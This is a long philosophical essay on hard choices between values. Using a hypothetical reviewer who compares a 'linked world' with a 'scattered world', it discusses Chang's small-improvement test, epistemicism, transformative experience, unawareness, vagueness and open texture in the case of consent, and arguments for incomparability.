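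The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested to Chang that your memory of the coffee may be fading by the time you drink the tea, which he said had happened to him with whiskies. She therefore offers a second example, in which you see two dresses side by side and ask which you like better. In *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?*, Chang (2012) repeats the test with ice cream and mango sorbet, adding marshmallows to the ice cream as the small improvement. She also applies it to pain. You may judge that a paper cut hurts neither more nor less than a few minutes of dull headache, but that they don't hurt equally either.

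The epistemicist's best answer builds on Chang's concession that people can be wrong about their own tastes when a difference is too small to notice, such as one extra grain of sugar. Chang says coffee and tea are not like that because they taste so obviously different. But the obvious difference is in flavour. The difference in how *good* they taste might still be too small to notice, and the difference in flavour might make it harder to notice, just as two people's heights are harder to compare when one is standing and the other is sitting.

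Epistemicism looks weakest when applied to taste. Two people's heights don't depend on what anyone can tell about them, but it is hard to see what would make the tea taste better to you if you never noticed it, however carefully you compared the drinks. An epistemicist who insists that it does taste better must accept that you could like one drink more than the other without being able to discover it.

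The reviewer can be the authority on whether she likes the idea of the linked world, but her question is whether it would be a good future for humanity, and she can easily be wrong about that. Chang herself says that choices where we have this kind of authority are uncommon and may be exceptions to a rule. Someone could therefore give up epistemicism about matters of taste, such as tea, and keep it for futures.

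### The committee that has read everything

Chang's next example has no such authority. A philosophy department must decide whether Aye or Bea has shown more philosophical talent in her published work. The committee members read all of it, discuss it in detail, collect opinions from around the world and analyze the letters of recommendation. They calmly conclude that neither has shown more talent than the other. According to Chang, they don't feel uncertain, because they believe their research has given them positive evidence that neither is better, rather than just failing to show that one is.

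An epistemicist can accept that the committee has learned from its long search that neither candidate is likely to be far ahead. But the search would probably have ended in the same way if Aye were very slightly more talented, so the committee cannot tell a slight lead from no lead. Someone who looks at two sticks from across a room has evidence that neither is much longer, and may well say that neither is longer. If one of them grew by a millimetre, she would say the same, and she would be wrong at least once.

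People on real committees also talk more loosely than the small-improvement test requires. Dorr and colleagues imagine the chair of a hiring committee saying that two candidates have equally good CVs. It would be silly to object that one more class as a teaching assistant would have put one of them ahead. They suggest that "equally good" here covers everything within a broad band, and that mentioning a tiny improvement makes people apply a finer standard. Neither candidate is better by the coarse standard, but the improved candidate counts as better than she was before once the fine standard applies. If the standard changes partway through the argument, the premises are never all true at once.

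In her later article, Chang argues that people can in principle reach practical certainty, or enough confidence for what is at stake, even in hard choices. If you have left for work and are fairly sure you switched off the kitchen lights, you have practical certainty, because little depends on it and going back to check would be foolish. You would need more confidence about the gas stove. If the relevant facts and values in hard choices were always out of reach, we might as well toss a coin instead of agonising, which Chang finds implausible.

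But the scored worlds show that deliberation can be worth the effort even if it never ends in certainty. With the weight on closeness anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, choosing the wrong world could lose the reviewer up to 1.4 points. Suppose she thinks hard and narrows the range to between 0.5 and 0.6. She still doesn't know which world is better, but even if she decides by tossing a coin, she can now lose at most 0.5 points.

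### Why would so many people be wrong?

If epistemicism is true, people who judge that neither option is better are usually wrong, because exact ties must be rare. Chang thinks such judgments are very common, and that the more systematic they are, the less plausible it is to dismiss them as mistakes. She asks epistemicists to explain what goes wrong. She considers whether people confuse having no way to find an answer with there being no answer, but rejects this explanation because people like the committee members seem to have positive evidence that neither option is better.

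An epistemicist can point out that some comparisons are much easier than others. Katz, in *Incommensurable choices and the problem of moral ignorance*, describes a buyer who cannot decide between a Toyota and a Honda but could easily choose between two otherwise identical Hondas if one cost a few dollars less. A buyer who knew too little about the cars would behave the same way. She can see that the cheaper Honda is a better buy without knowing how good a Honda is, but she needs to know that to compare it with a Toyota. Ignorance would therefore produce the pattern that the small-improvement test relies on. It doesn't yet explain the step from "I don't know which is better" to "Neither is better".

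Dorr and his colleagues have an explanation for that step. People say of a man with thinning hair that he is not bald but not *not* bald either. Taken literally, this is a contradiction, so "not" here probably means "not definitely". "Neither is better, and they aren't equal" may likewise mean that none of the three relations definitely holds, which is compatible with one of them holding. As evidence, Dorr and his colleagues note that philosophers giving examples seldom say outright that neither of two things is better. Parfit writes that we "might claim" this, and Chang supposes that we "rationally judge" it.

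Dorr and colleagues also show that the underlying habit of thought can lead people to make the same mistake at many similar steps without noticing it. A series of careers might alternate between law and music and slowly improve, so that each seems neither better nor worse than the next. Anyone who finds each neighbouring pair hard to rank will also be inclined to deny, for each pair, that one is a good career and the other isn't. But the series begins with a bad career and ends with a good one, so at least one of those denials is false.

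This largely meets Chang's demand, though it helps those who blame vagueness at least as much as those who blame ignorance. It works less well for the committee, whose members might insist that they mean what they say. Chang has not proved them right, and she calls her own grounds for doubting the epistemic view "by no means conclusive". Andersson and Herlitz agree with her on the general point and note that asking experts would not tell us whether losing one's hearing is worse for health than losing one's speech. That is a good reason to think that experts do not know the answer, if there is one.

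Regan's view that there is always an answer may be right, but the taste examples make it hard to accept for every comparison. The claim that many important comparisons are hard because of ignorance is much easier to defend, and none of Chang's examples counts against it.

### Experiences that nobody can value in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that some choices involve ignorance that no amount of prior research can remove. She calls an experience epistemically transformative if you cannot know what it is like until you have had it. It is personally transformative if it changes what you care about or who you are. Becoming a parent may be both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* credits her work with reviving interest in the subject.

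Paul's argument targets the standard theory of rational choice, in which a person puts a value on each possible outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's probability and chooses the option with the highest total. According to Paul, someone who has never had a child cannot do this calculation because she cannot put a value on what having one will be like for her. Any value she bases on imagining it would be made up. The experience may also change her preferences, so she would have to choose between the values she has now and the ones she would have afterwards. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives these as Paul's two reasons for holding that such decisions cannot be made rationally in the standard way.

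Paul also imagines an offer to become a vampire, with new powers and an elegant life. A friend who has accepted tells you that you cannot understand what being a vampire is like while you are human. Paul proposes that you can still choose rationally if you choose for the sake of revelation, that is, to find out what the new life is like, whether or not you will enjoy it.

The linked world fits her description closely. The reviewer cannot know what it is like to directly feel a crowd's joy or a neighbour's shame, and living that way would probably change how much she valued having her mind to herself. But choosing the linked world for the sake of revelation seems much harder to defend than accepting the vampire's offer, because she would be using other people's lives to satisfy her own curiosity.

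The reviewer's position also differs from a prospective parent's. Paul's argument is about choices a person makes by asking what her own life will be like, while the reviewer is asking what would be good for humanity. She can know that the linked world has little privacy, or that nobody in it grieves alone, without having lived there. But she cannot learn from a description how much the shared feeling itself is worth to those who have it, which is one part of the comparison.

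### Asking someone who has been there

The main objection to Paul is that the standard theory requires only an estimate of an experience's value, and a person can make that estimate without being able to imagine the experience. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) argue this about parenthood in *Expecting the Unexpected*. Someone who has never eaten a particular fruit cannot know how it tastes, but if most people who try it enjoy it, she has good reason to expect that she will too.

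Suppose 100 people try the link for a year. Eighty describe a closeness that the reviewer scores at 9 out of 10, and the other twenty find it smothering, which she scores at 4. She gets an average of 8, the linked world's closeness score in the earlier example, without knowing what shared feeling is like.

Psychologists have tested how well this works in small matters. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Daniel Gilbert, Matthew Killingsworth and colleagues asked 25 undergraduate women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and personal profile, while others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. The second group predicted more accurately. The result was the same in a second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would feel about another student's evaluation of them. Participants in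 both experiments wrongly expected information about the event itself to be more useful.

*Predicting What We Will Like* (2015), by Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues, including some of the same psychologists, found that the advantage did not always hold. People sometimes predicted their reactions better from a stranger's reaction than from a description of the thing, and a friend's reaction was sometimes no better a guide than a stranger's. The reviewer should therefore take reports from a trial of the link seriously, even if they conflict with what she imagines from the planner's description.

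However, a speed date lasts five minutes and doesn't change a person's values. The participants in these experiments were also students predicting from other students' reactions. Volunteers for a trial of the link would probably be unusually keen on closeness, so their enjoyment might be a poor guide to everyone else's.

Personal transformation creates a deeper difficulty. If most of the 100 volunteers refuse to give up the link after a year, the link may be good, or it may have turned them into people who cannot bear to be without it. Even if every vampire were glad to be a vampire, a human could reasonably decline to become one. The reviewer can learn from testimony how satisfied people will be by the standards they end up with, but not whether she should use those standards. Testimony from a thousand more volunteers would not answer that question.

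### Possibilities nobody has listed

To assign probabilities, the reviewer needs a list of what might happen. A reviewer who suspects the list is incomplete can add an entry for "something else", but has little basis for judging how likely it is or how good or bad it would be. Economists and philosophers call this condition unawareness.

Ignorance can produce what looks exactly like a gap in value. Suppose that the reviewer has settled the weights, and closeness gets 0.6. The linked world then scores 6.0 if one of the listed forecasts comes true, and the scattered world scores 5.6. Suppose also that the scattered world's score is reliable, because its societies are fairly like those of the past. The linked world is stranger, and the reviewer thinks there is a one in five chance that it will turn out in a way nobody has listed. She has no idea how good that would be, so she allows any score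 from 0 to 10.

The linked world's expected score is then four-fifths of 6.0, which is 4.8, plus one-fifth of the unknown score. This expected score could be anything from 4.8 to 6.8, a range that includes the scattered world's 5.6, so she cannot say which world is the better bet. The planner then adds the better health service, which raises the linked world's score from 6.0 to 6.2 if things go as forecast and makes no difference otherwise. The new range is 4.96 to 6.96. The improved linked world is a better bet than the original whatever the unknown score is, but she still cannot say whether it is a better bet than the scattered world. The small-improvement test detects this pattern, although every outcome in the example has an exact score and the weights are fixed.

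Here the reviewer knows how likely something unlisted is, but not how good or bad it would be. If she is also unsure how likely it is, she may have what philosophers call imprecise probabilities, a set of probability estimates with no reason to prefer any one of them. Bewley's model of incomplete preferences, in which a person ranks two options only when all her estimates agree on the order, describes her well.

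There is no agreed rule for how she should revise her probabilities when she thinks of a new possibility, even though thinking of one might be expected to narrow the range. In a 2013 article, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed "reverse Bayesianism", a rule under which the old possibilities keep their relative odds. Suppose she gave a thriving linked world a 75% chance and a failing one 25%, then thinks of counterfeit affection and gives it 20%. The rule would lower the first two figures to 60% and 20%, keeping the odds between them at three to one. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), the philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson argue that this is wrong as a general rule, because a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. If affection is easy to counterfeit, people might stop trusting one another even where nobody is faking, and then the odds of failure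 relative to thriving should rise.

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl reject imprecise probabilities. In *Consequences of comparability*, they argue from their logic of comparatives that everyone has an exact degree of confidence in every proposition in which they have any confidence at all, though they admit that this may seem absurd. If they are right, the reviewer already has an exact degree of confidence that the linked world will go in some unlisted way, though she may be unable to say what that degree is. Her confidence can still be badly founded, so she would have little reason to trust a ranking that depended on it.

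She can check whether unawareness is the source of her trouble by asking which world she would choose if the linked world were certain to go as forecast. Here she would choose the linked world, by 6.0 to 5.6, so she lacks only knowledge of what the unlisted outcomes are worth. If she still could not choose, unlisted possibilities would not be the whole explanation.

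## Vagueness: when value words have no settled application

A reviewer who knew everything that would happen in the linked world might still be unable to say whether its people consent to sharing their feelings. The difficulty comes from the vagueness of the word "consent", not from a missing fact.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes cases that are borderline only for a particular method from cases that no method could settle. A mother may be unable to tell by looking whether her son is obese, but she can weigh and measure him to calculate his body mass index. If someone cuts one head off a two-headed man, everyone can see what happened, but examining the man more closely won't settle whether he has been decapitated. Only the second kind of case concerns the reviewer, since better measurement can settle the first.

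### Removing one grain at a time

The heap paradox, also called the sorites, shows why borderline cases trouble logicians.

1. A million grains of sand, piled up, make a heap.
2. If a pile is a heap, it is still a heap after someone removes one grain.
3. Therefore, a single grain is a heap.

Applied 999,999 times, the rule about removing a grain leads from the claim that a million grains are a heap to the claim that a single grain is. The first claim is true, the second is false and each step is simple logic, so the rule must be wrong. But if it is wrong, then for some number n, a pile of n grains is a heap and a pile of n − 1 grains is not. Hardly anyone believes that "heap" has such a cutoff.

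Similar arguments work for "bald", "child" and many moral words. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, imagines a father watching his two-year-old in a park. He may look away for one second but not for five minutes, and no particular second seems to make the difference.

### Language, knowledge or the world

The most popular explanation is that people have never settled exactly what their vague words mean. Suppose "heap" has just three sharpenings, or ways of making it precise, which require at least 50, 100 and 150 grains. A pile of 200 grains is a heap on all three, so it is definitely a heap. A pile of 120 is a heap on only two, so "This is a heap" is neither definitely true nor definitely false. "This either is a heap or isn't" is still definitely true, because it is true on every sharpening.

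The theory, known as supervaluationism, also explains what is wrong with the rule about removing a grain. On every sharpening, some grain makes the difference, so the rule is definitely false. But the grain differs from one sharpening to another, so no particular grain definitely makes the difference. Critics find this evasive, because a supporter asserts that there is a last grain and then adds that she doesn't mean there is a sharp boundary. Another problem is that the edge of the borderline region seems no sharper than the edge of the heap.

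Timothy Williamson accepts the sharp boundary. He holds that "This is a heap" is always true or false, and that vagueness is a kind of ignorance. The boundary depends on how all speakers use the word, and a slight change in their habits would move it. Suppose someone judges correctly that a man is bald if he has fewer than 3,832 hairs. Had people used "bald" a little differently, the cutoff would have been 3,831, and she might well have made the same judgment and been wrong. She was right by luck, so she did not know where the cutoff was. Many philosophers find it incredible that such untidy habits could fix an exact number. Even if they do, the reviewer could not find the boundary by learning more about the linked world, although learning more could remove most of her other ignorance.

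According to the remaining theory, some vagueness is in the world itself. Schoenfield uses a test from the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, by which vagueness is in the world if it would remain even for people who knew everything and spoke a perfect language. Gareth Evans argued in 1978 that no object can be vague in this way. Suppose that a and b are one object, but that the object itself makes it vague whether they are. Since a is definitely a, and b is the same object, b must also be definitely a. So it isn't vague whether a and b are one object, which contradicts the supposition. Defenders of vague objects reject some of the logic in this proof, and the idea that objects can be vague has revived since the 1980s.

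In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked English-speaking philosophers around the world whether vagueness lies in language, knowledge or the world. Of the 1,431 responses reported in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 52% accepted or leaned towards language, 24% knowledge and 21% the world. Respondents could pick more than one answer, and 26% gave some other response. The question was about vagueness in general, and some respondents might answer differently about "wrong" than about "bald".

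### How a vague description spreads to a comparison

Vagueness can arise when a reviewer describes a future ("Do these people consent?") or when she compares it with another ("Is it better?"). Whether "better" is itself vague in hard comparisons is disputed, but a vague description can make a comparison unclear even if "better" is not vague.

In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson supposes that a country's military strength depends entirely on how many men of military age it has, and that men of 57 are borderline cases of "military age". Country A has 20,000 more men of 57 than country B, while B has 10,000 more men of 50. A is ahead by 10,000 if men of 57 count, and B is ahead by 10,000 if they don't. It is unclear which country is stronger, even though the number of men of each age is known and there are no competing values to weigh.

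### Words made for familiar lives

An unprecedented world will produce many more borderline cases than a familiar one, because people work out how to apply a word only as far as they need to, and they haven't needed to for cases nobody has met. John Locke imagined a prince and a cobbler who wake up with each other's memories. In ordinary life the same body and the same memories always go together, so past use of "same person" doesn't settle whether the prince is now in the cobbler's bed.

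Friedrich Waismann named this feature of words "open texture" in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts 2019) defines a word as having open texture if there could be something for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether the word applies. Waismann imagined a cat that grew to a gigantic size, or that people could revive from death, and asked whether it would be an extraordinary cat or a new species. He also imagined a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation. People hadn't decided what to call such things because they didn't expect to meet them.

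Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. People can make "pink" more precise because they can see where its boundaries are unclear, but they can't close a gap in the meaning of "gold" before they know where the gap will appear. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises him for conflating points about meaning with points about knowledge. His examples are still useful without his account of how open texture and vagueness are related.

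Technology has already made it unclear how to apply the word "mother" in some cases. The word used to be easy to apply because the woman who produced the egg also carried the child and, adoption aside, usually raised it. Three different women can now do these things, and Simon Blackburn, whose dictionary entry Shapiro and Roberts quote, thinks it is fruitless to ask which of them is the real mother.

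Such cases can multiply quickly. Suppose a word depends on five features that always occur together, so every case has either all five or none. If a new world lets each feature vary separately, there are 32 kinds of case, and nobody has ever needed to classify 30 of them. Many of the 30 may be easy because they closely resemble a familiar case, but some will not be. The linked world would also create unclear cases for many words at once. For example, it may be unclear whether a man has lied if he says he is fine while everyone near him can feel that he isn't, or whether a couple is alone together if a hundred neighbours share their mood.

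*Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument (2023)* points out that Waismann was writing mainly about empirical concepts. Applying open texture to value words therefore takes it further than he did. "Consent" is a good word to try it on, because it describes what people do and also bears on how others may treat them.

The reviewer should also be slow to conclude that a question has no answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can find where a snake's tail begins by following the rib cage to its end, though the question may sound pointless.

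### Do the linked people consent?

Suppose children in the linked world receive the link at birth. When they turn eighteen, they learn exactly how it works and choose whether to keep it. One young woman sincerely says yes. While she was deciding, she felt how much her parents and neighbours wanted her to stay, and she cannot tell how much of her own wish to stay came from them.

Dougherty (2016), in *Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention*, observes that people make an agreement by communicating their choice, and that it typically binds them if they make it voluntarily and understand its terms. Spelling out "voluntarily" adds more conditions.

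| What normally accompanies consent | The young woman's case |
|---|---|
| She communicates a yes | Present, and others can feel that she means it |
| She understands what she is agreeing to | Present, though she has never lived without the link |
| Nobody threatens, deceives or drugs her | Present |
| She can refuse now or withdraw later | Present, though leaving would be painful |
| Nobody else's feelings enter hers directly while she decides | Missing |

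Hospital consent forms don't mention the feature she lacks, because every patient has always had it. People influence one another with arguments and tears, but no one has ever had another person's wish appear among their own.

On a lenient sharpening, a person consents if the first four features in the table are present. On a strict sharpening, all five must be present. On either one, a patient who knowingly agrees to an operation consents, and a patient whose surgeon lied to her does not. The two sharpenings give the same result for every patient so far, but the young woman consents only on the lenient one. If both sharpenings are admissible, "She consents" is neither definitely true nor definitely false.

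Someone might argue that only one sharpening is admissible. Defenders of the strict sharpening can argue that the link spoils consent as a drug does, by giving a person a wish that isn't hers. Defenders of the lenient one can reply that a mother's tears may also change what her daughter wants, and most people would say the daughter still consents. The link is like the drug because it bypasses the daughter's judgment, and like the tears because it conveys what someone honestly feels. A good argument that one similarity matters more would settle the case, and the reviewer ought to look for one. But past use of the word is little help to her, since nobody has had to choose between the two similarities before.

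Even the strict sharpening has a heap paradox. If a dial controlled the strength of the link, other people's feelings would reach the young woman more faintly at the lowest setting than they would through their faces, and at the highest they would drown out her own. No single notch seems to end her ability to consent. *Vague Value* (Dougherty 2013) describes two sources of vagueness, and both make the young woman a hard case. A moral word may depend on a scale with no clear threshold, as when someone may save a friend instead of a few strangers but not instead of very many. It may also depend on a cluster of features, only some of which are present.

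Her case can change which of the two worlds ranks higher. The earlier example gave the linked world 8 for closeness and 3 for freedom, and the scattered world 4 and 8. Suppose the linked world's freedom score should be 3 if its people do not consent and 7 if they do. With closeness and freedom weighted equally, the scattered world averages 6.0, while the linked world averages 5.5 on the strict sharpening and 7.5 on the lenient one. The ranking therefore depends on what the reviewer means by "consent", even though she has no doubts about the weights.

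### Settling it by definition

Choosing a definition can settle how people use a vague word without settling whether an act is wrong. Shapiro and Roberts suggest that people could agree to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. A man of 1.83 metres would then not be called tall, but nothing else about his life need change. More can depend on whether someone has consented, since consent can make the difference between surgery and assault. If the reviewer adopts the lenient definition of consent, she allows other people's feelings to enter the minds of millions who, by the strict definition, never agreed to it. If this wrongs them, it does so whichever definition she chooses.

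People can also mistake a definition for a discovery. Someone could declare that "decapitate" means removing a head, and if his audience thought he was drawing on expert knowledge of the word, they would not notice that he had given it a new meaning. If the planner reports that 97% of the linked population consents, the reviewer may take this for a measurement, even though the figure depends mostly on a definition.

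Another remedy is to use new words. Doctors can distinguish a genetic mother from a gestational mother, and the planner could report lenient and strict consent separately. This would make its description clearer, and the reviewer should probably insist on it. But even with separate terms, a court still has to decide which woman will bring up a child, and the reviewer still has a decision to make.

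Legal philosophers have a more promising approach. Hrafn Asgeirsson grants that a judge can tell no better than anyone else whether a borderline case *is* drunk driving, but he thinks someone who knows what the legislators intended may be better placed to say whether it *should count*. The reviewer can similarly ask what the requirement of consent protects people from, and whether the link exposes them to it. She has a reason to prefer the lenient definition if the requirement protects people from lies and threats, and the strict one if it protects their ability to form wishes of their own. Both reasons concern how to treat people, so she could not find them in a dictionary.

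### Can moral vagueness be merely verbal?

Schoenfield thinks the usual theories of vagueness cannot explain why people lie awake over borderline moral questions. She contrasts these questions with the colour of an apple that James Hutton Kidd bred in 1924. He could not decide what colour it was, and it became known as Kidd's Orange Red. She remarks that even a great lover of apples will not lie awake wondering whether it is red. Her argument is addressed to robust moral realists, who believe that moral truths are part of the structure of the world and do not depend on how anyone thinks about it.

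She imagines a couple agonising over whether it would be permissible to have an abortion at 150 days to avoid missing a holiday. A linguistic anthropologist gives them survey data on how their community uses the word "permissible", and they find that, given this usage, the abortion counts as permissible. They are relieved, but they shouldn't be, because survey data is not a reasonable way to settle a moral question, even if it might be a reasonable way to settle whether a man is bald.

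Schoenfield argues that if the boundary of "permissible" moves whenever people's usage changes slightly, the anthropologist's data could settle the matter after all. Williamson's theory has the same problem, because it attributes our ignorance of the boundary to how easily usage could have moved it. So the realist should say that small changes in usage don't move the boundary. Something else must then fix what the word means. If a single precise property fixes it, the word isn't vague. If several properties are equally suitable, and no agreement about usage could narrow them down, borderline cases would remain even in a perfect language. She concludes that, for a robust realist, any moral vagueness must be in the world.

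One reply is that the folders could never settle a truly borderline case, because they would show only that usage is unsettled. This is fair, but Schoenfield can answer that usage would still settle cases just outside the borderline region, and it is odd to learn the answer to *any* hard moral question from a survey of vocabulary.

Sud (2019), in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, gives a more ambitious reply, that "wrong" gets its meaning from its role in practical reasoning, such as the step from judging an act wrong to blaming the person who did it. Communities that apply the word to slightly different acts still use it for this purpose, so their disagreement doesn't change its meaning. But several precise properties may suit the purpose equally well, and then it is unsettled which of them "wrong" stands for. The vagueness is in language, and the anthropologist's data is irrelevant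 to it. The realist then has to accept a great many precise moral properties (wrong₁, wrong₂ and so on), each with a slightly different boundary, which Sud admits may not be attractive.

Others defend the theories that Schoenfield rejects. Wen offers realists an account on which the reference of moral words does shift, and Hawthorne (2022) argues in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism* that recent objections to hidden moral boundaries fail. A hidden boundary is harder to accept for moral words than for "bald", because some philosophers hold that a fact nobody could ever know could not guide anyone's actions, and so could not be a moral fact.

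Schoenfield does not defend vagueness in the world against its critics, and she allows that a reader who finds it unintelligible might give up moral realism instead. That choice is awkward for many philosophers, since 62% of respondents to the PhilPapers survey accepted or leaned towards moral realism. But giving up realism might not solve the problem. *The Problem of Ethical Vagueness for Expressivism* argues that expressivists, who take moral statements to express attitudes, cannot adequately explain ethical vagueness either.

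Sud's reply shows that Schoenfield has not proved that vagueness is in the world. But it does not show that the reviewer could settle how to treat people by making her vocabulary more precise. If "wrong" is unsettled between several precise standards, choosing one means deciding whom to blame and what to allow.

### Settling it by agreement

People can sometimes settle a borderline moral question by agreement, because an agreement changes what they owe one another. Dougherty's example is a noisy party in a neighbourhood with no customs about noise. Noise at eight in the evening is clearly fine, at three in the morning it is clearly wrong, and at half past eleven it is borderline. If all the residents agree to allow parties until midnight, noise at half past eleven becomes permissible, because each resident has given up a claim to quiet.

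This works only when the people who might have a complaint can waive it. Residents cannot settle by vote whether a foetus has the moral status of a person, because any complaint would be the foetus's, and the foetus has not agreed to anything.

Asking the people of the linked world whether the lenient definition is good enough for them would not settle the question. They would feel one another's wishes while they answered, so their agreement would count as consent only if the lenient definition were already correct. Adults who have not yet joined can consent by either definition, but they can waive only their own claims, not those of the children who would receive the link at birth.

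## Incomparability: when no relation of value holds

Suppose the reviewer has settled what counts as consent, and what every other unclear word in the planner's descriptions means, but still cannot rank the linked world against the scattered one. She may begin to think that the two worlds are incomparable as futures for humanity, meaning that no positive relation of value holds between them in that respect. They could still be comparable in narrower respects, such as privacy.

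Joseph Raz thought two items were incomparable if none of the three standard relations held between them, so he treated any pair that passed his version of the small-improvement test as incomparable. In her *Introduction*, Chang describes an apparent counterexample. Eunice is a philosopher with a near-twin who has slightly more technical skill and writes slightly less clearly. Neither has more philosophical talent, and it seems reasonable to deny that Eunice would surpass her twin if she were a tiny bit more talented. Yet the two are so alike that it is hard to believe their talents are incomparable.

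Raz could insist that even two nearly identical options are incomparable if skill and clarity don't trade off against each other. Incomparability would then be much less dramatic than the word suggests. Otherwise, an argument for incomparability has to rule out every positive relation, including any that everyday speech has no word for.

### Many values

One argument starts from the number of different things people value. Andersson and Herlitz trace the modern discussion to Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty", which suggested that kinds of liberty may conflict because they are absolute values with no common measure. The philosopher Bernard Williams later separated four things that people might mean by calling values incommensurable:

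- No single currency measures all values.
- Some conflicts have no independent value that could resolve them.
- In some conflicts, there is no value of any kind that one could appeal to for a rational resolution.
- No conflict of values ever has a rational solution.

The reviewer could accept that no single unit measures every value and still rank the two worlds, just as people rank holidays without pricing them. The claim that no conflict of values can be resolved rationally is hard to believe, since someone who breaks a lunch date to take an injured stranger to hospital has resolved one. She should worry more about the claim that some conflicts can't be resolved by appeal to any value, but the number of values involved doesn't show that her conflict is one of these.

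Reducing everything to a single value wouldn't guarantee that all options could be compared. Chang cites John Stuart Mill's view that values differ in quality as well as quantity. Lying in the sun and hearing long-awaited good news are both pleasures, but one is lazy and the other intense, and this difference could in principle make them incomparable.

People may also mistake a sense of loss for evidence of incomparability. James Griffin warned against this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Someone who chooses two scoops of vanilla ice cream over one of chocolate gives up something the vanilla cannot replace, even if she clearly prefers the vanilla. Likewise, a reviewer who approves the linked world may mourn the loss of privacy, whether or not the worlds are comparable.

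### A million dollars for a friend

Raz also argued that some goods are incomparable because of what it takes to have them. Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, illustrates Raz's argument with a billionaire who offers you a million dollars to end a close friendship. Most people would refuse, and would be indignant at being asked. Raz thinks this response is part of being a friend. People leave friends behind for better-paid jobs elsewhere without causing indignation, so the offence lies in exchanging friendship directly for money.

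Raz argues that a person who responds in this way must believe that friendship and money are incomparable. She cannot think that the money is worth more than the friendship, or the same. If she thought the friendship was worth more, she should be willing to buy a friend, but she would refuse to do that too. Raz concludes that people who don't believe the two are incomparable are incapable of friendship.

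Chang replies that you can believe a friendship is worth more than a dollar and still be a good friend. She also points out that incomparability is symmetrical, so believing that friendship and money are incomparable doesn't express any special regard for friends. Believing that friendship is *vastly* better does express that regard, and people often mean something like this when they call a pianist's performance "incomparable".

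This belief is also compatible with refusing to buy friends. Someone might rank avoiding any such trade first, having the friend second and having the money third. Raz considered this ranking and admitted that it fits people's choices, but denied that it reflects how they value friendship. He thought it would commit them to saying that anyone who gives up friendship for money acts against reason, whereas he believed most of us see such a person as merely missing out on one good while gaining another. Chang doubts this. If someone has the necessities of life but no friends, and could find friends as easily as luxuries, he does seem to make a mistake if he chooses the luxuries.

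Even if Raz is right, his conclusion applies only to people who take part in friendship. He allows that friendship and money may be comparable for everyone else, and he recognises no neutral standpoint from which to ask whether they really are. His conclusion is therefore much weaker than the claim that no relation of value holds between two things.

### Comparisons with no point

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson does make a claim about everyone. She holds that the value of a thing consists in the attitudes that it is rational to have towards it. If nobody has a good practical reason to compare the overall value of two goods, she argues, no comparison of them is true, and the goods are incomparable. She gives three conditions under which this happens:

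- The comparison is boring or pointless, like a ranking of every work of art ever made.
- It makes sense to leave the choice to whim or mood, as on a free Sunday afternoon.
- The goods play such different roles in our thinking that it is incoherent to compare them directly. If you could save your dying mother only by giving up a friendship, you would ask what you owe to each person, without comparing their overall value.

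Chang answers that almost any comparison could have a point in some situation. A judge must compare a piece of doggerel with subway graffiti if both are entered in a youth art contest, though the comparison would otherwise seem silly. Even if you are free to choose a dessert on a whim, you can have a good reason to compare the nutrition in the cake and the mousse. In the case of the mother and the friend, Chang thinks Anderson wrongly assumes that comparable goods must have some value in common.

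Whether Anderson's argument supports incomparability also depends on the definition of incomparability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, her view makes it neither true nor false that one good is better than another, and so supports indeterminacy. Chang's *Introduction* would still count such goods as incomparable, because it requires only that no positive relation truly hold between them, but the stricter test in Chang's handbook chapter would not.

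The reviewer's comparison has a point, because someone has asked her to choose. Her choice might still meet Anderson's condition about different roles. If linking children at birth wrongs them, she may have to reject the linked world however good it is, and she could do so without ranking the two worlds.

### The talentless sculptor

A difference in kind between two things is not enough to show that they are incomparable. Many people find Mozart and Michelangelo hard to compare because music and sculpture are so different. But Mozart is obviously more creative than Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor whom Chang invents. If the difference between music and sculpture were enough to make two artists incomparable, Mozart and Talentlessi would be incomparable too. Chang also uses Talentlessi to argue, through a chain of ever better sculptors, that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable.

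Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, answers that a very poor example may be easy to rank because nobody has to weigh anything. He scores careers for salary and working environment. One career has 5 for salary and 10 for environment, and a very poor one has 1 and 5. The first scores higher on both. If the poor career's salary score rises from 1 to 10, it pays better but still has the worse environment, so ranking the two now requires weighing salary against environment. Being able to rank the careers before the raise doesn't show that anyone can rank them afterwards. Talentlessi may similarly be worse than Mozart in every respect that matters to creativity.

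However, a poor option can be worse overall even if it is better in one respect. In Chang's example, a commuter who takes the train needn't worry about traffic, but the trains are so unreliable that driving is clearly more relaxing. Boot allows for such cases, arguing that people can disregard a negligible advantage and that even a fairly significant one may matter little beside the other option's much larger advantage. But judging that one advantage matters little beside another already seems to be a rough comparison.

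Boot's reply leaves open whether two excellent options of different kinds are incomparable. It doesn't save the claim that a difference in kind is enough to make them incomparable, but Raz's view did not depend on that claim. As Boot notes, Raz allowed that a large amount of one good may be better than a certain amount of another, even if a smaller amount of the first would be incomparable with it.

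### When nothing can make up for a loss

Chang describes a case in which the talentless-sculptor objection does not apply. From the 1930s on, many economists held that one person's well-being cannot be compared with another's. They could still rank some situations with a Pareto rule, under which one situation is better than another if at least one person is better off in it and nobody is worse off. If everyone is equally well off in both, the situations are equally good, and in all other cases they are incomparable.

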